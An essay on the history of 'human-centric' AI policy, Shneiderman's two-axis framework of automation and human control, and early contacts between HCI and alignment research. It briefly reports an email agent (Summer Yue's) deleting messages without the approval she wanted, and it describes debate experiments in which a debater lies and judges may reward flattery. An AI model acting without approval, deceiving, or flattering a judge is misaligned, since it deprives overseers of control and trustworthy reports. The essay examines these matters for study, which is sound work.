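Japan's government set up the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI in February 2019, and the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* followed in March. The council's 25 members included professors, executives from Toyota and Hitachi, and a representative of the Japan Medical Association. The first principle covers three of the four senses. It says that AI must not infringe the rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards, that it should expand people's abilities and let them pursue their own wellbeing, and that people must decide for themselves how to use it. Economic benefit comes under a separate principle on competition, which warns against AI concentrating wealth and influence in a few hands.

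The council didn't want people to become too dependent on AI, or efficiency to become an excuse for steering their behavior. Mike Cooley had similar fears, but he wanted to redesign machines, while the council relied mainly on teaching people to use AI properly. It asked legislatures and agencies to heed its principles and developers to write their own, but none of them had to comply.

The introduction to the principles mentions dangers to "the survival of humankind", by which the council meant environmental damage, inequality and resource depletion. The council presented AI as a key technology for solving these problems. One member, Hiroshi Yamakawa, also led an organization that hoped to build general AI modeled on the brain, but the principles don't address whether people could control such a system.

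### The EU expert group's draft

The European Commission formed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. The 52 members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also helped found two organizations concerned with existential risk, and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who feared that conscious machines might suffer.

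The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on December 18, 2018. The glossary defines "human-centric" AI as AI that puts human values first and serves citizens' wellbeing. The chapter on rights gives the term a legal meaning, which is that human beings have a "unique status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. The group also had a commercial motive, since it hoped ethics would give Europe "a unique brand of AI" and make people more willing to adopt it.

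In a section on longer-term concerns, the group named three possibilities: machines with subjective experience, machines that act on their own moral judgments, and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. It called these speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but thought the possible harm great enough to justify putting resources into understanding them. In a footnote on the third, the group made an argument similar to those in alignment research, that a system that designs its own successors might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing ensures that its goals survive the process.

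Alignment research also seems to have influenced a less conspicuous passage on human oversight in the draft, which requires AI systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". This is close to the problem that Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight.

The group told readers that it had not agreed on the longer-term section and asked for comments. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded, replied with its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In its summary, the center recommended learning from cybersecurity, exploring different degrees of openness and promoting a culture of responsibility, all of which an ordinary software company could have done without any opinion about superintelligence.

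### What happened to the longer-term concerns

The final text appeared on April 8, 2019, after the draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). That text keeps only a short passage on longer-term concerns, which recommends reassessing them regularly. The group moved the examples of these concerns to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic, and cut the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its alignment.

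Metzinger was bitter about the result. In a newspaper article, extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he accused the guidelines of ignoring long-term risks. That is an exaggeration, since the short passage survived. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, shared his disappointment. Haggstrom had helped Metzinger prepare text for the guidelines, without success.

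Metzinger blamed industry for much of what went wrong. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their lobby groups, and only four as experts in ethics. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, and automated identification by face recognition. According to members whom Klöver and Fanta interviewed, industry representatives then pressed successfully to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document.

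Metzinger (2019) said in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, that no non-negotiable red lines were left. He made this statement on March 19, the last day of the group's final meeting before it adopted the guidelines. The list of red lines was gone, but the final guidelines keep a general limit. If a conflict between principles has no ethically acceptable solution, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form, and some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against anything else. This rule is weaker than a ban on named uses because the developer usually decides whether it applies.

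The longer-term section had different opponents. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if its concerns stayed in the draft. Both had worked on AI4People, the project that supplied the draft's five ethical principles, so their departure would have been embarrassing. AI4People had drawn on several earlier lists of principles, including one from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had also co-founded.

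*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives a calmer account. Smuha coordinated the group and had reason to defend its work, but she confirms that members argued about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of that last meeting. She adds that the divisions often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed over whether general AI was one of them. All the members signed in the end, though each could have written a dissent.

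Industry lobbying may therefore explain the missing red lines, but it is a poor explanation for the shortened section on advanced AI. The people in that dispute all wanted AI to serve human beings but disagreed about what AI was likely to become.

### What the final guidelines required

The first of the final guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems* reproduces the three arrangements that the group accepted: "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command". A person in the loop can intervene in every decision, which the group thought was often impossible or undesirable. A person on the loop helps shape the design and monitors the system as it runs. A person in command decides whether and how to use the system at all. Summer Yue would have been in the loop if she had approved each deletion, but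 she was watching from her phone, so she was at best on the loop.

The guidelines were voluntary. On the day they appeared, the Commission welcomed them in a communication titled *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, which also created no new duties. The Commission used "human-centric" to mean that people are at the center and AI should increase their wellbeing, as Gasparotti and Hoffmann summarize it in *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019). According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), those who commented had welcomed the practical guidance for developers, suppliers and users.

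### The OECD and the G20

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. One of the five, "human-centred values and fairness", is mainly about rights. Under this principle, AI developers and operators should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and labor rights. The principle includes human oversight as a safeguard, described as a "capacity for human determination", where appropriate to the context.

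The G20 (2019) copied the OECD's five AI principles on June 9. Under the first, which covers wellbeing and economic benefit, AI should augment human capabilities, enhance creativity and reduce economic and social inequality. Augmenting human capabilities had been Engelbart's goal, and it was now official policy. The G20 governments "support" the principles but only "take note of" the accompanying recommendations on national policy. Neither the OECD's version nor the G20's is legally binding.

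Metzinger wrote in April that the United States and China had nothing comparable to the EU guidelines. By June, both governments had endorsed the G20's list of AI principles, although it is much shorter and leaves far more open to interpretation. The principles require AI to be robust and safe throughout its life, but they don't cover systems that might resist correction.

### The White Paper, the AI Act proposal and UNESCO

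In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out possible legislation for discussion. The European Commission describes it as largely inspired by the expert group's work. It proposed legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI and gave four examples of human oversight:

- An official reviews a refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect.
- A bank's system refuses a credit card application immediately, but the applicant can ask a person to review the decision.
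- A passenger in a driverless car can press a stop button.
- The car's designers make it stop by itself when its sensors become unreliable.

In the last example, people control the car in advance by setting limits it can't exceed. This is the only one of the four examples that works when nobody is paying attention, but Shneiderman, who wanted users to predict and direct their software, would probably have found it the least satisfying.

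Metzinger was disappointed again, this time by the White Paper. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, argued that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. According to Peschl's summary, they welcomed the White Paper's emphasis on trustworthiness but found ethics almost absent, and saw no plan to train people who could combine ethics with technical work.

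The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum, which is not part of the law, it argued that rules should be human-centric so that people can trust AI to be safe, follow the law and respect their rights. The proposal sorted systems by intended purpose, such as hiring or policing. It therefore had no obvious place for a general model with hundreds of possible uses, and even less for the self-improving AI of the 2018 draft.

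UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It puts human rights and dignity first, but its values also include the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems. It allows people to hand limited control to a machine because the machine works better, but the choice to do so must remain theirs, and as a rule they should not hand over life and death decisions. UNESCO asks governments to report on their progress but can't force them to follow the recommendation. The Recommendation's discussion of long-term effects is about how AI might unsettle people's sense of their own agency and worth, not about people losing control of AI.

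The four senses of "human-centric" differ in how easily anyone could check them.

| Meaning | Example from the documents | How to check a system |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | The EU guidelines start from the rights in the EU's treaties and Charter | Compare its effects with the law |
| Human oversight | The White Paper's official reviews a refusal of benefits | Test whether the official notices errors and overrules them |
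| Wellbeing | Japan's council wants people to pursue their own wellbeing | Agree on a measure first, then follow users over time |
| Economic benefit | The G20 wants AI to reduce inequality | Nearly impossible for one system, since the result depends on the whole economy |

A legislator can turn the first two into duties for a particular company. The other two work better as reasons for having a law.

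### From principles to law

The adopted AI Act follows that division. A Commission consultation paper, which Access Now reproduces in its reply, describes the Act as creating rules for "trustworthy and human-centric" AI and dates its entry into force to August 1, 2024. Article 1 of the 2021 proposal did not contain "human-centric", but Article 1 of the final Act makes the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI part of the law's purpose, together with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does not define "human-centric", and a company can't violate Article 1 by building AI that isn't human-centric.

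Article 14 requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and halt them with a stop button or similar control. Makers must also help those people remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article would probably not cover an assistant that tidies a private inbox.

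These legal requirements pose HCI problems. It is easy to check that a system has a stop button, but it takes a study to find out whether a tired official will notice a wrong recommendation. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), a paper by HCI researchers, argues that the Act's criteria are hard to put into practice and that its rules for certifying and verifying systems are ambiguous. It says the field must start on these problems within five years if it wants a say in decisions about the use of AI. Regulators have begun to need the field's help. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has sections on the human-machine interface and on the overseer's awareness.

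Concern about advanced AI entered the Act through a chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers had added by 2024. The chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks. The expert group had reduced a similar worry to a footnote five years earlier. The Act keeps the developer's duty to examine what a model might do separate from Article 14, which requires that a person be able to stop a system.

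The OECD brought human-centered AI and alignment slightly closer when it revised its AI principles in May 2024. It moved "human-centred values" from the heading into the text and changed "human determination" to "human agency and oversight". It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that behaves in undesired ways.

The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts remain voluntary. In the EU, the AI Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2, 2026, the date given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Article 14 was originally due to take effect for most high-risk systems on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for most of them.

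## Shneiderman's case for high automation with high human control, 2019–2023

Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that a machine can do most of a job and still leave a person able to overrule it. Many engineers had learned to treat automation and human control as a trade-off. Their standard reference was a scale of ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes the scale, which runs roughly as follows:

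1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It tells the person only if asked.
9. It tells the person only if it decides to.
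10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

At higher levels of the scale, the person first stops searching for options, then loses the power to block an action, and finally loses the guarantee of being told about it. Summer Yue wanted her agent to wait for her approval, as at level 5, but it acted without asking, as at level 7.

Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Even so, SAE International, the automotive engineering society, later adopted a similar six-level scale for self-driving cars. Shneiderman had taught the trade-off himself in the 1986 edition of his textbook, *Designing the User Interface*, which advised designers to balance automation against human control. By the 2016 edition, it advised them to ensure human control while increasing automation. The slides from his October 2019 talk at Stanford, *Human-Centered Artificial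 Intelligence*, turn the single line into a chart with two axes.

### Two axes instead of one

In February 2020, Shneiderman set out his full argument that how much a machine does and how much control a person has are separate questions. He argued that designers can increase automation without reducing human control, and usually should for complex, poorly understood tasks.

| | Low automation | High automation |
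|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera automatically sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. The user still sees the picture before taking it, chooses the framing and the moment, and can tap the screen to move the focus.

Shneiderman doesn't want every product to combine high automation with high human control, as the camera does. An airbag has to inflate before the driver can react, so he accepts full computer control there, with extensive testing beforehand and monitoring in use. He would not automate the piano, because people play it partly for the pleasure of getting better.

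Both computer and human control can be excessive. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Its designers were so sure it couldn't fail that the manual didn't mention it, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, so a jet's reverse thrusters work only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. "High" human control therefore doesn't mean the maximum a designer could give.

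Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Shneiderman's chart partly measure different things. The scale ranks systems by who decides and what the human is told, so a higher level means less human control by definition. Shneiderman's automation axis comes closer to measuring how much work the machine does. He is right that a camera can do much of the work for someone who still decides what to photograph. But the older approach can also account for this if raters score each part of a job separately. Sheridan and two colleagues proposed doing so in 2000, with four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

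### From a drip bag to a monitored pump

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain medicine to patients who are recovering from surgery or have severe cancer. The simplest version is a morphine drip bag, which regularly delivers a fixed amount regardless of the patient's pain. Adding sensors and a program turns it into an automatic dispenser that varies the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and bodily signs. This increases automation but gives the patient no more control, and the sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels.

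Another way to improve the drip bag is to give the patient a trigger to squeeze when the pain gets worse. To guard against overdoses, a lock prevents further doses for six to ten minutes after each one and limits the total over one to four hours.

Shneiderman's preferred version combines the trigger with the sensors. Machine learning tailors the dose to the patient and the disease, and the device explains why it limits the medicine. Staff in a hospital control center watch hundreds of pumps, handle power failures, and study the records to improve the next model. Shneiderman (2021) labels this the "patient-guided & clinician-monitored system" in slides for a later talk.

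The trigger is valuable because it passes on something only the patient knows, much as the person in an assistance game knows preferences that the robot has to infer. But the patient may have less control over the monitored pump than over the simple one with a trigger, because a program now decides how much each squeeze delivers. The hospital staff have more control with the monitored pump. Shneiderman's chart has one axis for everybody's control, so it can't show control moving from the patient to the hospital. His plan for the cars of 2040 raises the same difficulty, because he expects drivers to need less control as regional centers, similar to air traffic control, manage the flow of thousands of cars.

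### Supertools and teammates

Shneiderman also thought that designers were using the wrong metaphors. On his project page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) distinguishes two goals of AI research, imitating people and building useful products. He values both, but thinks designers go wrong when they apply lessons from the first to the second. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), his book pairs four common metaphors with alternatives he prefers.

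| Common metaphor | Shneiderman's alternative | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool, which extends its user's abilities | Digital camera, Bloomberg's terminal for traders |
| Teammate | Tele-bot, which a person operates from a distance | Mars rover, surgical robot |
| Autonomous system | Control center, where people supervise automated equipment | Johns Hopkins Hospital's control center |
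| Social robot | Active appliance, which does a well-understood job | Dishwasher, rice cooker |

In "Human-Centered AI", an essay in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman rejected a home robot that clears the table for an older person. He preferred a small dishwasher built into or beside the table, which people could load themselves. His slogan was "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". However, not all of his alternatives give people much control. He counted a pacemaker as an active appliance, though its wearer doesn't direct it from one heartbeat to the next.

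Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on how pilots and other operators keep track of a changing situation, defended the teammate metaphor in an email exchange with Shneiderman. HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* reprints parts of it. Shneiderman argued that people and computers are very different, so designers who think of a "supertool" are more likely to use what computers do best. Endsley conceded that AI at the time had no teammate-like qualities, but she wanted to know whether teaming with AI would become possible or desirable, and what abilities it would require.

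Endsley also chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which defines a team as members with different roles who depend on one another to reach a goal. A person and a dog can be a team, so a teammate doesn't have to resemble a person or have equal authority. The committee advised against giving AI human-like features, which removes much of the disagreement with Shneiderman.

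Research on teams can still reveal faults that a designer of tools might overlook, such as software that provides information only when asked. The committee describes a study in which software took one of three roles in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft and people took the other two. The software could communicate with them but didn't send the information they needed until they asked for it, which caused delays. The people gradually began to behave like the software, until coordination broke down.

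Researchers still disagree about whether AI should be more like a tool or a teammate. Tong considers Shneiderman the most vocal modern defender of the tool view, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) is a collection of essays on the question. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, starts from the observation that the term "teammate" has spread faster than the evidence about it. Xu takes a middle position, that AI can be both a tool and a collaborator as long as people lead and keep the final authority. This is sensible but leaves open the difficult question of how to make that authority effective.

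### Fifteen recommendations

Shneiderman did not expect good interfaces to make AI safe by themselves. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, gives five recommendations each for software teams, the organizations they work in, and whole industries:

- **Teams** should keep audit trails, adapt their working methods to machine learning, test their software, test it for bias, and build interfaces that explain what the system does.
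- **Organizations** need leaders committed to safety, hiring and training that reflect it, reports of failures and near misses, internal review boards, and adherence to industry standards.
- **Industries** need oversight from governments, accounting firms that audit AI, insurers that pay for failures, civil society groups, and professional and research bodies.

Several of these come from civil aviation. Shneiderman wanted a "flight data recorder for every robot" so that investigators could learn from accidents and near misses. Such a record could have shown when Yue's agent lost her instruction, but it wouldn't have saved her email.

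In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, Shneiderman replied to several objections. Critics said that software teams work too fast for such practices, and he answered that the injuries and damage from releasing half-tested software are worse than the delay. Others expected companies under financial pressure to lose interest in safety, so he proposed annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight. He also argued that careful regulation can speed up innovation, as it had with car safety and fuel efficiency.

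Shneiderman wants insurers to set requirements for AI as they do for buildings. This may be harder than he suggests, because insurers have long experience of fires and floods but no such record for a new kind of AI failure. He named OpenAI, which already employed alignment researchers, among the industry-supported research centers that might contribute to better governance. But his 15 recommendations are mostly about finding and correcting ordinary failures, and none deals specifically with a system that works around its overseers.

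### Three papers, a book and an email group

Shneiderman published his ideas about the two axes, the metaphors and governance in three journal articles, then expanded them into *Human-Centered AI*, which Oxford University Press released in February 2022. Each part of the book ends with a "skeptic's corner" on likely objections. The reviewer for HFES recommended the book and called Shneiderman a "kindred spirit" within computer science, but pointed out that human factors specialists had been making many of the same points for 40 years. The reviewer also wanted more references to their recent research, and thought that some of the later material on accident investigation had little to do with AI in particular.

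In March 2021 Shneiderman began sending weekly notes to a few dozen colleagues. By the hundredth note, in spring 2023, the email group had more than 3,000 subscribers. Each note drew 5 to 20 replies, which he summarized in the next one after giving their writers a chance to correct or withdraw what he planned to print. The group also commented on drafts of his book and suggested examples for it.

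In February 2022 Shneiderman posted a Wikipedia article on human-centered AI, but an administrator removed it as "not really notable yet". He tracked the term's spread through Google Scholar, where he counted 12 results for 2017, 49 for 2019, 283 for 2020, 755 for 2021 and 1,524 for 2022. The annual count rose more than fivefold in the two years after his first paper on the two axes, but Stanford, Xu and many others were using the term by then, so the increase can't all be attributed to him. The counts also don't measure whether anyone designed a product differently.

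The movement's most ambitious joint paper began at a one-day workshop at the HCI International conference in 2021. Ozlem Garibay and Brent Winslow led 26 co-authors, who spent two years writing its 47 pages. The paper sets out six "grand challenges" for AI: it should serve human wellbeing, be designed responsibly, respect privacy, follow human-centered design principles, have proper governance and oversight, and respect the limits of human thinking.

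When ChatGPT appeared, Shneiderman found it impressive as a supertool but wanted stronger protection against fabricated and abusive answers. According to his history for HCI International, he sided with people who wanted to pause its distribution while development continued.

### When the machine is too fast or the work too hard

The camera and the pain pump are easy cases for Shneiderman's framework because the photographer can see whether the picture is good, the patient can feel whether the pain has eased, and both have time to respond.

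Stock trading is a harder case, because trading algorithms have caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes. Shneiderman argues that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage, but this form of control works only when the damage is reversible. He later began sorting AI systems by their speed and the harm they could do, to help decide how much oversight each one needs.

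*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defends the two-axis framework but acknowledges that people can't supervise a system in real time if it acts faster than they can react, and that slowing it down sacrifices much of its value. Liu and Xu rely on the idea of "meaningful human control", which came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to be able to understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

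An airbag can meet both conditions although nobody controls it during a crash. It inflates in a serious collision but not on a bumpy road, and its engineers know what it can do to a passenger. The example is a good reply to the objection about speed, but it changes what control requires. When nobody can intervene in time, control depends on the machine responding to the right reasons by itself, which is close to what alignment researchers work on. Liu and Xu accept that a system under meaningful human control could still have harmful values.

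Liu and Xu also compare two approaches to self-driving. Tesla's Autopilot required drivers to be ready to take over, but before a 2018 crash one driver's hands were off the wheel for six seconds and warnings had no effect. Tesla later added a camera that checks whether drivers are paying attention. Waymo's driverless cars request help from a remote operator in unusual situations, and park somewhere safe if help doesn't come in time. Liu and Xu report that by 2023 the cars made about one request every 3,300 miles, which they see as progress in both autonomy and cooperation with people. The low request rate is weaker evidence of human control, because the car determines when to request help and won't do so for a mistake it hasn't detected.

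More time doesn't help a person who can't judge the work at all. Shneiderman's approach is to divide a job into smaller tasks, leave the reliable ones to AI, and let users keep the ones they want to control. Researchers on scalable oversight also divide up jobs, but their aim is more demanding because the small judgments have to add up to a sound judgment of the whole. Liu and Xu describe having doctors examine the original image of an eye scan themselves and write down why they accept or reject the AI's diagnosis. This should discourage them from just trusting the machine, but it depends on their being able to read a scan unaided. It wouldn't help someone check a long program they couldn't follow.

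The framework is hard to test because neither axis has units. Shneiderman called for objective measures of control and autonomy in 2020, but he placed products on the chart by judgment. He offers the elevator as an example of high automation with high control. Passengers choose little besides a floor, so their control is low if measured by the number of decisions they make, but high if measured by whether they get where they want to go.

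For an email agent, a researcher could measure automation by the number of messages it sorts without help, and control by the share of planted wrong deletions that the user catches and reverses. If users caught nine in ten mistakes in a list of 50 deletions but only four in ten in a list of 1,000, control would have fallen as automation rose, even though the buttons were the same. If a better display restored the rate to nine in ten, Shneiderman would be right about that task. He has shown that automation and control are distinct and that designers have sometimes achieved high levels of both, but not that they can keep doing so as machines take on more.

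Defenders can reply that the framework is useful without exact measurements. Xu treats it as a way to think about failures, which may come from too much automation or too much human control. Liu and Xu's proposal to give different people different controls also helps with the single-axis problem. Ordinary users might start and stop a system, experts might adjust its settings, and regulators might inspect its logs. A researcher could then test each group separately.

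Shneiderman still focuses mainly on the interface. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), he describes a March 2026 conference talk where he proposed adding a control panel to chatbots. ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles that most users didn't know about, and a panel could show them the available goals, tones and formats. Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, told him that calling AI "just a tool" might understate its effects, because a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know. The panel would help people ask for what they want and revise an answer they can read. It would help less with the long, complex tasks that another researcher, Ryen White, raised after the talk, because an agent may make hundreds of choices that a panel wouldn't list.

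## Where the two communities met before 2024

Shneiderman's framework is weakest where a person can no longer judge the machine's work, and much alignment research starts from that problem. Researchers from the two sides had several chances to discuss it before 2024. The earliest was a panel on where AI might lead in the long run, which Eric Horvitz convened in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Horvitz had written the 1999 paper on when software should act and when it should ask, and he later helped write Microsoft's 18 guidelines.

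### Horvitz's panel, 2008–2009

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, mostly well-known AI researchers. Nick Bostrom is not on the list. The panel worked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center in California.

Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, split the panel into three groups. As Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, one group examined the fear of losing control of intelligent machines. The panelists were skeptical of both loss of control and an intelligence explosion, but they still wanted research on verifying how complex systems might behave. The group also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Another group, on shorter-term problems, asked for more work on collaboration between people and machines, including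 smooth transfers of control and systems that can explain their goals and uncertainties. The third discussed law and ethics.

This arrangement assigned loss of control and transfer of control to different groups, although a failed transfer is one way to lose control. It also left out the people most worried about advanced AI. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he says, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

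In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host a successor, a program meant to last a hundred years and publish a study every five years. His framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), still lists collaboration and loss of control as separate topics. Under a third heading, safety, he asks whether a system could recognize that it doesn't know enough to act and turn to a person for help. His email assistant had already done a simple version of this, and Stuart Russell soon made such uncertainty central to his work.

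### Asilomar again, and the Partnership on AI

The Future of Life Institute brought a much more mixed group to Asilomar in January 2017. Horvitz, Selman and Russell were on the organizing committee, and the sponsors included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the participants, both of whom had written about the dangers of superintelligence for years. It also lists Anca Dragan, who studied how robots and people interact, and Daniel Weld, who would later help write Microsoft's guidelines. Tom Gruber, a former head of design at the company that created Siri, also attended.

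The main sessions covered the economy, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics. One panel discussed how AI automates and augments work, but no session focused on how people understand and direct the systems they use. Dragan and Gruber sat on a panel about creating human-level AI, so people with a background in design and interaction were present, but they mostly discussed the risk community's questions. The best-known result was a list of 23 principles for AI.

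In late 2016, the largest technology companies formally established the Partnership on AI, a permanent organization that the two communities shared. Its *About Us* page includes welcoming statements from both Bostrom and Fei-Fei Li. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reports that by January 2017 the board included Gruber and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and had written about accidents in machine learning.

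The Partnership on AI divided its work into six themes. One, safety-critical AI, called for systems aligned with the ethics and preferences of the people they affect. Another, on collaboration, included helping AI systems and people to "resolve uncertainties about human goals", which is close to a description of an assistance game. Members could choose their theme, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute announced that it would focus on safety-critical AI. The collaboration theme went to a separate group of about 30 people from companies, universities and civil society, who first met in November 2018. The group's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework & Case Studies* contains 36 questions for describing how a person and an AI system work together, with seven examples, including doctors using magnetic resonance imaging and passengers in autonomous vehicles. The questions help people compare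 such cases, but an alignment researcher could not have used them to train or test a model.

### Irving and Askell's case for studying the judge

In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI asked social scientists for help in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that alignment methods which learn from people's answers depend on how good those answers are, and that people are biased, lack expertise and run out of time. Researchers therefore had to run experiments to find out which ways of asking produce good judgments, and most alignment researchers weren't trained to do this.

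Their main example was debate, a proposed training method that works as follows:

1. Two AI systems give different answers to a question.
2. They take turns arguing for their own answer and attacking the other.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner, so both systems learn to convince the judge.

Suppose two AI systems debate where someone should go on vacation, with a human judge. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the argument about the passport, without having thought of the problem first. Debate might therefore let people supervise answers they could not have worked out alone, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

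Debate works only if the most convincing argument is also true. Judges who give up a prejudice once someone points it out will reward the system that does so, but judges who enjoy having a prejudice confirmed will reward flattery, and training will then make the systems better at flattering. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only for judges above some level of ability. They admitted that this was only an intuition and that nobody knew whether most people reach that level.

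No AI system of the time could debate difficult questions in ordinary language, so "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judge. The paper compared this to HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, although its participants would know that no machine was involved. A good test needs a question whose answer the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, a plausible false answer, and some facts the judge can check. The debaters' voices and timing should not reveal which of them is lying.

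OpenAI researchers tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew to mark supposed ears or bricks, plus a single pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly, though an AI system might not.

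The researchers also held debates about theoretical computer science in front of people who didn't know the subject. In one, even the judge who was present believed the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realized it. In a later debate, about how quickly quantum computers can solve a type of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. This judge and several people who read the transcript identified the honest debater. The question had changed as well as the format, so the comparison proves little, and Irving and Askell said the transcripts were not real data. Still, a designer would recognize the first failure, because the debater had no way to see what the judge had understood.

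It is harder to find people who are good at lying. If honest debaters win only because experts have little practice at deceiving people, we can't infer from the result how debate would work with an AI system trained to win. Irving and Askell thought that comparisons between debate formats would carry over to AI better than absolute success rates would. This seems right, though they had no evidence for it yet.

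OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) listed psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law among the fields that could help. The paper said that several OpenAI researchers had helped organize a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and were still meeting with its participants, and that OpenAI planned to hire social scientists full time. This collaboration largely bypassed human-computer interaction (HCI), the field closest to the problem. The paper did not list HCI, although it used one of the field's methods and HCI researchers regularly test how people judge what a computer tells them.

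### Learning to cook with a stranger

Dragan, an investigator at Russell's center, approached the problem from robotics. AIES's *How We Talk About AI (And Why It Matters)* lists a talk in which she treated choosing an AI system's objective as a collaboration between the person and the machine. AIES is a conference on AI, ethics and society whose 2019 sponsors included both the NSF and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to its *Program Guide* (2019).

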